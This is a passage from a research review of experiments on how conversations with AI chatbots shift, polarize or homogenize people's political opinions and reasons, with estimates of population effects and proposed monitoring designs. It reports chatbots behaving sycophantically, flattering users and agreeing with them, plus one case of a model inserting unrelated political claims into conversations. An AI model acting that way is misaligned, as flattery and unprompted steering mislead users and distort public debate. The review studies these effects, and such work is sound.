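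Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, clean energy, voting rules and the design of AI chatbots. They randomly assigned each of 4,088 participants to one of 12 topics and one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1). Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest chatted about travel. In the policy discussions, the model's only instruction was to keep its name and maker secret, so its replies should be close to its default answers. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

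Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. This was true of the questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not of the control group. It also held among people of the same party and among people with similar starting opinions, which suggests that the conversations did more than harden existing views. The spread and the partisan gap, however, did not follow the polls:

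| | Deliberative polls | Conversations with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Change in SD | −0.13 | +0.11 (politics), +0.10 (chatbots) |
| Change in partisan gap | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The SD rose, but not significantly more than in the control group, and the change in the partisan gap was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.71). Still, if one conversation with an ordinary chatbot strongly depolarized people, the SD or the partisan gap should have fallen. The result also counts against a strong pull toward the models' own positions, because with a starting SD of 3, a pull weight of 0.2 would lower the SD by 0.6 points.

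A weaker pull could still be present, because conversations also change opinions at random, and the spread this adds could hide the pull. With a starting SD of 3 and a pull weight of 0.1, the pull alone would reduce the variance from 9 to 7.29. Random changes with an SD of about 1.5 would raise it to 9.6, which is an SD of 3.1. Opinions would then move by an average of about 1.2 points, up or down. Hewitt and colleagues found average changes of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on those about chatbots. Some of that movement is survey noise, so this calculation shows only that a pull weight of 0.1 is compatible with their results.

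They suggest sycophancy as a possible reason the conversations didn't depolarize people, but they didn't test it. Sycophancy could explain why the spread of opinions didn't fall, and it fits the experiment in which GPT-4o moved toward its users. But agreement alone doesn't widen the spread, so if the standard deviation really rose, the chatbots must have exaggerated their users' opinions or changed them at random.

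The main limitation is that nobody measured or varied the models' positions on the 65 proposals, so the results can't distinguish between two explanations for why average opinion shifted as it did in the polls. The conversations may have taught people facts that any good discussion would bring out. Or users may have moved toward the models' positions, which may be close to those that informed citizens reach.

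The six models' effects on opinion didn't differ significantly on any topic after correction for the number of tests, so comparing the models doesn't help tell depolarization from convergence. If the models share a position, people who use rival products could all converge on it, but if their positions differ, the similar effects suggest that a model's position matters little. Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could ask the six models the 65 questions, if the models are still available, and check whether average opinion moved toward the models' answers.

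The contrast with the polls is hard to interpret. Poll participants met people who disagreed with them, read briefing materials and questioned experts, while chatbot users talked with a model for ten minutes. The chatbots may have failed to narrow the partisan gap because the conversations were short or because no other people took part. The analysis of the partisan gap also wasn't part of the original plan.

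In contrast, *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that people's values grew more alike after conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The two results could both be right, because values differ from policy opinions and those participants answered at several points in time.

### Chatbots that argue against each user

The clearest reports of depolarization come from experiments in which researchers told the chatbot to disagree. Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* describes two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants first gave their opinions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. A GPT-4o-mini chatbot then argued against whichever opinion was furthest from the midpoint. One version was blunt, and others acknowledged the participant's point of view. The control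 group talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

When Hruschka and Appel combined the two experiments, extremity fell 0.27 to 0.28 SD more among people who had argued with a chatbot than in the control group. In the first experiment alone, the groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.236).

The chatbot's manner made no difference to how extreme participants' opinions were, but it made a large difference to how warmly they said they felt toward people who disagreed with them. A chatbot that acknowledged participants' views and asked questions raised these warmth ratings by 0.23 SD relative to the control group and by 0.55 SD relative to the blunt chatbot. The blunt version therefore seems to have made people's opinions more moderate while making them colder toward their opponents. If researchers had measured only one of these outcomes, their choice would have determined whether the conversation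 looked like a success or a failure.

Another problem is that each participant discussed the issue on which they had given their most extreme answer, so regression to the mean should reduce extremity in every group. The figures suggest that it did. Across all groups, including controls, extremity fell by about 0.6 points, from 4.1 to 3.5. The chatbot's effect of 0.27 SD is only about 0.3 points, so extremity must have fallen by roughly 0.4 points in the control group, which discussed firefighters. Without a control group, the effect would have looked more than twice as large.

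It also implies a small pull weight. A person who starts 4.1 points from the midpoint is 8.2 points from the equally extreme opinion on the other side. If the chatbot argued for that opinion, a shift of 0.3 points covers about 4% of the distance. Because the chatbot always opposed the user, the experiments can't show whether GPT-4o-mini would moderate people without being told to.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* has a similar limitation, because the chatbot's side again depended on the user's. Its 83 participants talked with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about whether economic growth helps the environment. Of those whose chatbot opposed them, 59% changed their stated position, but so did 33% of those whose chatbot agreed with them and 31% of those whose chatbot gave arguments for both sides. These shares include people who went from a clear position to being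 unsure. Much of the 59% could therefore reflect answers that were already unstable. The difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots wasn't statistically significant, and there was no control group without a political conversation.

The agreeing chatbot may have influenced how people talked more than it influenced their opinions. Participants next discussed the same topic with a member of the research team who disagreed with them. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of these exchanges, while those who had used the opposing chatbot did so in 31%.

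### Feelings toward the other camp

Three experiments from 2026 concern hostility more than opinion, but they differ in what they show about whether opinions moved.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* tested whether people become less hostile when a member of a party doesn't behave as they expect. In the experiment, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue, described their position on it, and then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot belonged to the participant's party and whether it agreed with the participant. They compared the other groups with participants whose chatbot belonged to their party and agreed with them.

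At the start, participants rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other one on a 100-point scale. An opponent who agreed with them reduced this difference by 5.3 points relative to the comparison group, mostly by making them warmer toward the other party. An ally who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly by making them colder toward their own. Affective depolarization can therefore mean that people like their own side less, and only separate ratings of the two parties can show this. The disagreeing ally had a detectable effect among Democrats but not among Republicans.

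Participants also came to see the two parties' positions as closer together, but their own opinions didn't measurably change, whether the chatbot argued for or against those opinions. Many participants had little room on the scale to become firmer in their views but plenty of room to soften them, yet those whose chatbot disagreed with them didn't moderate more than the comparison group.

This seems to conflict with the results of Hruschka and Appel, but the experiments differed. Hruschka and Appel required at least six messages, chose each person's most extreme issue and compared their groups with people who hadn't discussed politics. *Challenging Partisan Expectations* had shorter conversations, and its comparison group also discussed politics. If talking about an issue makes everyone slightly less sure, that effect would appear in Hruschka and Appel's results but cancel out in the other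 study.

A month later, the differences in warmth had disappeared. The only effect that remained was that people who had met a disagreeing ally saw their party's position as further from their own.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports five studies, with 3,960 partisans, that used chatbots told to speak as typical members of the other party. In one study, Democrats who had talked to a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy rated their warmth toward Republicans at an average of 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among those who had debated cats and dogs. In another, a five-minute conversation raised warmth by nearly 10 points, but only about 1 point remained a week later, which was not statistically significant in the planned test. After a conversation about immigration, 67% of people chose to talk to a real opponent, compared with 61% in the control group.

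The main outcomes didn't include participants' own opinions on environmental policy or immigration, so these effects on warmth support neither explanation of opinion change. But the studies do contain evidence about how people adopt a model's picture of the world. The researchers gave the chatbots six survey questions about environmentally friendly consumption, with answers from 1 to 5, and compared the results with those of real partisans:

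| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real partisans | 4.15 | 3.73 | 0.42 |
| Chatbots speaking as partisans | 4.58 | 3.08 | 1.49 |

The chatbots made the parties look about three and a half times as far apart as they were. But people's beliefs about the other party became more accurate after the conversation, especially among Democrats, who had started with an even more exaggerated idea of Republicans. This result is less secure than the results on warmth because it comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group. It still shows that moving toward a model can make people better informed even when the model is wrong, though anyone who fully adopted the chatbots' picture would still exaggerate the gap.

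The third experiment did measure opinions on the issue. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view on topics such as postal voting and oil drilling. Most debated a chatbot that argued the other side, while 58 wrote an essay without one. The chatbot therefore argued against some participants' real opinions and defended others'.

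People moved 0.20 SD further toward the opposing view when the chatbot attacked their real opinion. The gap between their feelings toward people on the two sides of the issue also narrowed by a similar amount. Arguing with the chatbot moved opinions more than writing an essay did, but only among participants who argued for their own view. Few people wrote essays, so that comparison is less reliable than the one between the two kinds of conversation.

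This result is useful evidence about what people move toward, because the chatbot's side shouldn't matter if discussing an issue simply makes people more moderate. Some theories of persuasion also predict the opposite result, since participants who had to argue against their own view were producing reasons to change their minds. The chatbot's arguments appear to have persuaded participants more than their own did. But Zhu and colleagues set the chatbot's side according to each user's opinion, so they couldn't test whether a whole population would gather around one position.

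### Chatbots with a position of their own

The voice experiment on feminism by Frantzi and colleagues is the closest study to the central design. The side the chatbot took didn't depend on the user. The 616 participants started with an average of 4.7 on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). The next table gives each chatbot arm's shift relative to the control arm. The last column divides each arm's slope by the control arm's, using figures from the study's regression.

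| Chatbot's stance | Mean shift | Slope (b) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | −0.96 | 0.75 |
| None assigned | −0.37 | 0.88 |
| "Too far" | +0.38 | 0.94 |

All three shifts were statistically significant. The two chatbots with assigned stances moved people in opposite directions, which a pull toward the midpoint can't explain. The two groups' means ended up 1.34 points apart. If the chatbots' replies would score 0 and 10, the pull weight was about 0.13. If they would score 2 and 8, it was about 0.22. Scoring the replies would show which estimate is closer.

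The chatbot with no assigned stance is the most relevant to everyday use. The average was already slightly below the midpoint of 5, and this chatbot moved it further below. People who began closer to "too far" moved more, as expected if the chatbot were pulling them toward a point near the other end of the scale.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the fixed point. They imply that the control arm averaged about 4.5 after the recordings. With a shift of −0.37 and a slope of 0.88, that puts the fixed point at about 1.4. Fieller's method gives an interval from the bottom of the scale to about 3.8, which excludes both the midpoint and the population's average. For the "not far enough" chatbot, the estimate is 0.6, with an interval up to about 2.2. The slope for the "too far" chatbot was too close to 1 to locate a fixed point, and that chatbot could have moved everyone by the same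 amount.

The study by Frantzi and colleagues is the best evidence here that an unprompted chatbot can draw people toward one side of an issue. But it doesn't establish convergence on the model's position, because they inferred GPT-4o's lean partly from the shift in opinions instead of measuring it beforehand.

The transcripts provide separate evidence that GPT-4o leaned toward "not far enough". It cited facts or examples in 98% of conversations when defending that stance and in 88% when defending "too far". It hedged in 89% of conversations when arguing "too far", far more often than in the other arms. Frantzi and colleagues point out that good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer, whichever way the model leans. Social norms could also have affected participants' answers. The limits of the response scale are less of a concern, since the results held without the participants who had extreme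 opinions.

The change in spread is harder to interpret. Across all participants, the SD rose from 2.68 to 2.84, partly because the arms moved in different directions. The control arm also seems to have become more varied. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the later SD to the earlier one, so a slope of 1.02 and a correlation of 0.94 imply that the control arm's SD grew by about 8%. After allowing for both effects, the chatbot arms ended with an SD roughly 5% lower than the control arm's. The sample is too small to distinguish that difference from zero, but if it is real, the chatbots reduced the spread relative to the control arm even though the overall SD rose.

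A second language model judged the chatbot sycophantic in 98% of conversations without an assigned stance, because it praised users or softened its disagreement. This sycophancy made people enjoy the conversation more and find it more persuasive, but had no detectable relationship with how far their opinions moved. It is different from the slope s, because a chatbot can flatter someone while its arguments favour the other side.

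Earlier experiments found that a position built into a model can influence its users. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* describes work by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues on an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. People who wrote with it became more likely to adopt that side's view. Frantzi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models shifted people's opinions without being instructed to persuade. They also cite a 2026 study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes without their noticing. The researchers chose the bias in these studies, so the results don't show what biases ordinary models have.

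The persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues described in *Science* in December 2025 moved people by an average of 0.94 points when converted to a scale from 0 to 10. On feminism, the chatbot with no assigned stance moved people about two fifths as far. The one that defended "not far enough" moved them as far as the persuasive chatbots did, although it was told only to maintain its position. The comparison is loose because the topics and methods differ, and it covers only conversations that researchers arranged. In the eight-week field experiment, people who chose their own topics were much less affected.

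### What each design could rule out

The table covers the experiments described in detail above. Only two of them included a chatbot that was not told which side to take.

| Study | Side the chatbot took | Measures reported | What the design could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | Its own, which nobody measured | Mean shift, SD, partisan gap | A strong pull toward any point, but not a weak pull toward M or the midpoint |
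| Hruschka and Appel | Against each user | Extremity, warmth | Neither explanation |
| *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* | Against each user, with them, or both sides | Share who changed position | Neither explanation |
| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* | For or against each user | Extremity, warmth, perceived distance between parties | Neither explanation |
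| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | That of a typical opponent | Warmth, beliefs about the other party, willingness to talk | Neither explanation |
| Zhu and colleagues | For or against each user | Movement toward the opposing view, feelings | Moderation that doesn't depend on the chatbot's side |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Two fixed stances, or none assigned | Mean shift, slope, SD of all arms together | A pull to the midpoint as the only effect, but not an equal push in every arm |

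## What is known about repeated use and whole populations

Repeated conversations with a chatbot change people's opinions far less than multiplying the effect of one conversation would suggest, because people rarely raise any particular topic, the effect of each conversation fades, and anchoring draws people back toward their original opinion. For example, if one conversation moves opinions by 0.3 points on a 10-point scale, multiplying that by a year of weekly conversations gives a shift of more than 15 points, which is larger than the whole scale.

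### How often people ask and how long effects last

Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic on 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. At the rates on the researchers' own platform, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss immigration once or twice a year and abortion about once every five years. These are averages, and the people who raise politics most often are probably the most politically engaged, a group whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

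Effects also fade between conversations. In the *Science* study of persuasive chatbots, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, or about 15% of its original size.

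Suppose a user discusses a policy once a month, each conversation pushes them up by 0.3 points, and 40% of any shift survives until the next one. After the second conversation they are 0.3 + 0.12, or 0.42 points, above where they started. After the third they are 0.47 points above. The shift levels off at:

long-run shift = effect of one conversation / (1 − share that survives until the next)

This is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5 points, measured right after a conversation. Multiplying 0.3 by 12 would have given 3.6.

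The formula assumes that effects fade at a steady rate, which may be wrong. Losing 60% every month would leave about 1% after five months, much less than the seventh that remained in the later study. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that most of an effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts. If a seventh of each monthly conversation's effect were permanent, these remainders would add up to another 0.5 points in a year. Whether they add up is unknown, and the anchored rule would limit the total.

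### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the most direct test of whether such effects build up. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the study's chatbot platform, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three arms for eight weeks. In one arm, 1,422 people used a chatbot that argued in passing against their view of universal basic income (UBI) when there was an opening in the conversation. Another 1,106 used an unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, and at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

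| | Eight weeks of occasional argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support on a yes-or-no version of the question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the chatbot's remarks on UBI | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The smaller effect was barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069 SD. The change of 1 percentage point was indistinguishable from zero.

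Participants also answered a question about UBI every week. The seven weekly estimates of the difference between the arms ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was statistically significant. The difference should have grown if the arguments' effects had accumulated, but there was no clear upward trend.

In the arm with occasional arguments, UBI came up in an average of about 2.2 conversations per person. Multiplying that by 0.36 SD per conversation gives a predicted shift in opinion of 0.8 SD, more than 20 times the measured effect.

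Limited exposure explains only part of the difference. About 60% of the people in that arm encountered UBI, and assignment to the arm raised the share who saw an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. From that increase, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 SD on the people the arguments reached. Limited exposure therefore roughly halved the average effect, but even the people reached moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. A sentence or two in a chat about something else seems much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

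Fading may explain some of the rest. The estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD among people who had an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey, and 0.087 SD when the researchers widened the window to a week. Fading would produce this pattern, but the comparison isn't randomized, because it selects people by what they talked about after the experiment began. The researchers also cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so the experiment doesn't show how long either effect lasted.

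The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often universal basic income (UBI) would come up. The third of participants predicted to discuss it most had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to discuss it least, but their opinions moved no further.

The experiment measures persuasion under ordinary use. It doesn't test whether everyone drifts toward one position, because each chatbot opposed its own user.

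The arms with the unmodified chatbot bear more directly on that question. Participants in those arms talked to DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 for eight weeks and answered weekly questions about UBI and other policies. Someone could measure the two models' positions on those policies and check whether participants' opinions moved toward them. But no arm went without a chatbot, so any drift toward a model's position could also come from the news.

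Effects elsewhere could be smaller or larger. Few Americans have settled views on UBI, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so a chatbot would probably have less influence on views about abortion or during a heated campaign. But the study's chatbot was deliberately restrained. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully or train it to be more persuasive, though users might notice. Even with the restrained version, participants were more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it.

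### Political discussion before and after ChatGPT

Another way to study long-run effects is to compare what people wrote before and after chatbots became available. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) does this for r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. The data cover the three months before and the three months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and the same months a year earlier. Subtracting the earlier year's change from the later year's removes ordinary seasonal shifts.

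They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as a Democratic phrase and "gas prices" as a Republican one. After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 further left and those by conservative-leaning authors 0.003 further right. Average toxicity, which a model scores from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.002, against an overall average of 0.173.

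Converted to a scale from 0 to 10, each camp's shift was only 0.015 points. Wang and colleagues still call the shift substantial, because it would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. The shift can be both small and substantial if most comments score very close to zero, because a small change in score would then move a comment past many others.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to sycophancy. Comments that they classified as AI-assisted tended to agree with the post they answered. This made replies to the author's own side more partisan and, to a lesser degree, replies to the other side more moderate. The pattern doesn't look like convergence on a left-leaning model, which should have moved conservatives to the left. Neutral authors did shift slightly left, but only about a tenth as far as the partisans moved.

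That explanation depends on identifying AI-assisted comments, which is the study's weakest step. Wang and colleagues used a detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote a text, and labelled the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as AI-assisted. The detector gave the average comment a probability of only 28.6%, although three of the four periods in the data ended before ChatGPT existed, so it must have given low scores to much human writing. Longer and more predictable comments also score as AI-like, so the label may partly reflect differences in style among human comments.

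The timing raises further doubts. The study covers only ChatGPT's first three months, and the shift appeared immediately, whereas an effect of adoption should grow as more people use it. To check for other causes, Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had launched three weeks, six months or a year earlier, and found no polarization at those dates. This counts against both a trend already under way and the midterm elections of 8 November as the cause. These checks can't rule out events after the launch, such as the criminal referral of Donald Trump on 19 December. Among less active authors, who showed most of the polarization, the six-month check found a shift in the opposite direction, so their language may vary for reasons unrelated to AI.

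Wang and colleagues also caution that text shows what people express, not what they believe. Someone can post a more partisan comment with ChatGPT's help without changing their opinion, and a less toxic comment isn't evidence of warmer feelings toward the other party. The result is best read as a warning that chatbots could widen the gap in public discussion even if private conversations with them narrow the gap in opinion.

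### An estimate for a population

A rough estimate of how much chatbots shift average opinion is:

shift in the average = share who ask × effect per conversation × share of the effect that persists

Surveys differ on how many Americans ask chatbots about elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 election in mid-October. caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. The highest figure comes from a September AP-NORC poll. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 21% of adults in that poll had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide who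 to vote for.

The middle estimate of a conversation's effect is 0.37 points, which is how far GPT-4o with no assigned stance moved opinions on feminism. The high estimate is 0.94 points, which is how far chatbots moved opinions when told to persuade. The low estimate is 0.08 points, which is the pull weight of about 4% implied by Hruschka and Appel's experiments multiplied by an assumed distance of 2 points between M and the average user.

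The share that persists is 40% after one month and about 14% after five to ten months. The highest figure, 60% after three weeks, comes from the social media pilot by Velez and colleagues.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who ask | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| Effect per conversation, in points | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Share that persists | 14% | 40% | 60% |
| Shift in the population's average, in points | 0.0009 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

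The high estimate is about 130 times the low one, partly because the three columns use effects measured at different times. If all three used the one-month figure of 40%, the highest estimate would still be about 30 times the lowest.

The estimates assume one conversation per person. Asking every month would raise the middle estimate from 0.022 to 0.037 points, by the formula for repeated conversations. But the surveys counted people who asked about any candidate or issue. If only a fifth of them asked about the policy in question, every estimate would be a fifth as large. The calculation also assumes that all the chatbots push the average the same way. If half of the users consulted a model that pushed equally hard in the other direction, the average wouldn't move.

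No individual would notice a shift of 0.022 points. In DeliberationBench, people's answers to political questions changed by an average of 0.94 points between two surveys, partly at random. In a large population, random changes largely cancel out because some people move up and others down, but a shift in a shared direction doesn't, however small it is for each person.

This matters most when a majority decides the outcome. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on 5 with an SD of 3, raising everyone by 0.022 points would move about 0.3% of the population across the midpoint. The high estimate would move about 1.6%, and the low one about 0.01%. Either of the first two shifts could change the result of a close referendum, but the third is unlikely to.

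### How to monitor a population

General opinion polls can't detect changes this small. With an SD of 3, detecting a shift of 0.022 points between two polls would take almost 290,000 respondents in each. Changes in spread are also hard to detect. If 15% of people talk to a chatbot with a pull weight of 0.12 and 40% of the effect persists, the population's SD falls by only 0.7%, which would take more than 150,000 respondents per poll to detect.

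A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can do better by comparing members who ask chatbots about a policy with members who don't. The middle estimate implies a difference of about 0.15 points between the groups one month after a conversation. Detecting that difference takes about 2,300 people in each group if people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8.

Following the same people also helps researchers avoid mistaking growth in chatbot use for a change in opinion. Haner (2026) reports that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Suppose the original 9% averaged 6 on a policy question and the newcomers averaged 5. The average among users would fall to 5.6 without anyone changing their mind, and a researcher who polled different users each year might report that chatbots had made people more moderate. Questions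 about use also need constant wording. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February 2026 that 13% of adults used chatbots for news, but its survey asked a different question, so the 2-point difference from August may not be growth.

People's own reports don't show what a chatbot told them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying human–AI interaction over time, notes that companies own much of the relevant data. It describes alternatives such as diary studies and systems that let users donate anonymized chats. Panel members could donate their political conversations, and researchers could score the chatbot's replies as they do when measuring M.

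The researchers should measure M for every policy in the survey whenever a company releases a new model or changes a model's instructions. They should also keep the model's replies, because the company may withdraw the old model.

The next step is to compare users of different chatbots. eMarketer's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* gives Pew's figures for the share of adults who have used each product: 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 14% for Meta AI. These add up to 99%, about twice the share of adults who use chatbots, so many people have tried more than one. A survey comparing these users therefore has to ask how often they use each product, not just which ones they have tried.

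Users also choose chatbots partly by their politics, as the experiments with Grok and Claude found. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes lasting differences between the groups, and matching users by party, age and starting opinion removes some others. But people who pick Grok may already be moving to the right. Surveying people several times before any of them start using a chatbot would reveal such a trend. People whose employer chose their chatbot are especially useful to study, because their politics didn't determine which one they got.

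The most informative time to compare chatbots is when one model's position changes and another's doesn't. Suppose users of chatbots A and B both average 6 on a policy, and both models' positions are at 7. An update then moves A to 5. Over the next three months, users move 5% of the way toward whatever position is attracting them.

| | Users of A | Users of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| M after the update | 5 | 7 | −2 |
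| Change in average opinion, if users converge on the model | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.1 |
| Change in average opinion, if chatbots pull users to the midpoint | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

A's users move down by 0.05 points in both cases, so looking only at them couldn't separate the explanations. The difference between the two groups can separate them. It equals the share of the distance that users cover multiplied by the difference between the changes in the models' positions, and any news that affects both groups equally cancels out.

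One such change happened in May 2025, when, according to Velez and colleagues, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Researchers with a panel already running could have compared Grok's users with everyone else before and after the change, although such a brief episode might have had no measurable effect.

With the same correlation of 0.8, detecting a difference of 0.1 points on one policy takes about 5,000 users of each chatbot. Combining 20 policies on which A's position changed could reduce this to a few hundred, if people's opinions on those policies moved independently. Using many policies also allows a stricter test. Under convergence, A's users should move up on policies where M rose, down where it fell, and no differently from B's users where neither model changed. Researchers should group people by the chatbot they used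 before the update, because those who dislike the new answers may leave.

Two problems would remain. Users talk to friends who use other chatbots or none, which spreads the effect to those friends and shrinks the difference between the groups. Also, if a company trains its models on users' conversations, which is the feedback that could lead to lock-in, M's opinions may reflect those of its users instead of shaping them. Surveys from before M's release can help show the direction of influence. If M is influencing its users, their opinions should start to shift after the release, while a shift that began earlier suggests that the users influenced M.

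## When a loss of variety in beliefs does harm

People can grow more alike in ways that a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't measure. Suppose one supporter of a carbon tax worries about floods, another wants the revenue for schools, and a third distrusts oil companies. After a year of asking chatbots about the tax, all three support it as much as before, but each now gives the same reason, that it is the cheapest way to cut emissions. The mean, the SD and the partisan gap haven't changed. But if that argument turns out to be wrong, all three lose their reason for supporting the tax.

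Belief diversity therefore includes the reasons people give, the topics they notice and the words they use. Each needs its own measure.

### Counting reasons and comparing texts

To measure variety in reasons, a researcher can ask people to explain their answers, group the reasons that mean the same thing, and calculate each group's share, p. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) does this with the claims in language models' answers, using a formula from ecology called Hill–Shannon diversity:

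effective number of reasons = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

The part in brackets is the entropy of the distribution. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes the result as an effective number of equally common elements. If a population splits evenly among four reasons, the effective number is 4. If 70% give one reason and 10% give each of the others, the number falls to about 2.6.

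Coverage is a simpler measure. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the portion of all valid answers that a source provides. Models repeatedly asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers gave only Euclid's classical proof. When asked to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Coverage doesn't depend on how common each answer is, so in the example with four reasons it stays at 100% while the effective number falls.

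Researchers should calculate these measures for the whole population as well as for each person. If four people each hold a different reason for their view, and all of them replace it with the same three reasons from a chatbot, each person has more reasons than before, but the group has gone from four reasons to three.

To compare wording, researchers turn each text into a list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair. If one person uses "cost" three times and "freedom" once, and another uses "cost" once and "freedom" three times, the similarity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/(√10 × √10), or 0.6. Texts with the same proportions score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives the cosine distance.

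The way texts are turned into numbers determines what the comparison detects. TF-IDF counts words and gives more weight to those that few other texts contain, so it mostly detects shared wording. An embedding is a list of numbers from a neural network, which produces similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Neither method measures the position a text takes, since "the tax will raise prices" and "the tax won't raise prices" are close on both.

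A comparison can also show what people's writing is converging on. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) proposes comparing essays by people alone, by an AI alone, and by people using an AI. If the assisted essays resemble the AI's, the AI has replaced the students' thinking. If they fall midway between the AI's essays and the unassisted ones, the students' thinking has blended with the AI's. If they resemble neither, something new has emerged. The AI's own essays play the same role as M does on an opinion scale.

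### Topics that models stop mentioning

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, looked for topics that disappear during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They asked eight families of open models for the best way to tackle climate change, using 64 wordings and repeating each 50 times, and sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics.

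Post-training narrowed the answers. Renewable energy came up far more often, while social and political approaches and alternative economic systems came up less. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the larger assistants as in the smaller raw models. At that ratio, a topic that came up in half of the raw models' answers would come up in 98% of the assistants' answers. On poverty and homelessness, the average distance between the key terms in the answers fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Universal basic income came up more often, and reform of landlords' practices came up less.

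Commercial models from several companies mostly followed the same pattern, though they mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open assistants did. Asking them to brainstorm before answering restored some of the variety. ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, stayed closest to the raw models.

This study tests what models write and doesn't measure what users come to believe. A user who asks about landlords will still get an answer about them, so the narrowing matters most for people who ask an open question and don't know which options are missing.

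### Shared wording without shared ideas

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined completed human work rather than models' answers. The data are 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, from 2019 to mid-2026. Many of these programs need an arbitrary starting number, called a random seed. Programmers already favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, before ChatGPT's release, and its share grew about four times as fast afterwards. By May 2026, 92% of the programs with a seed used 42.

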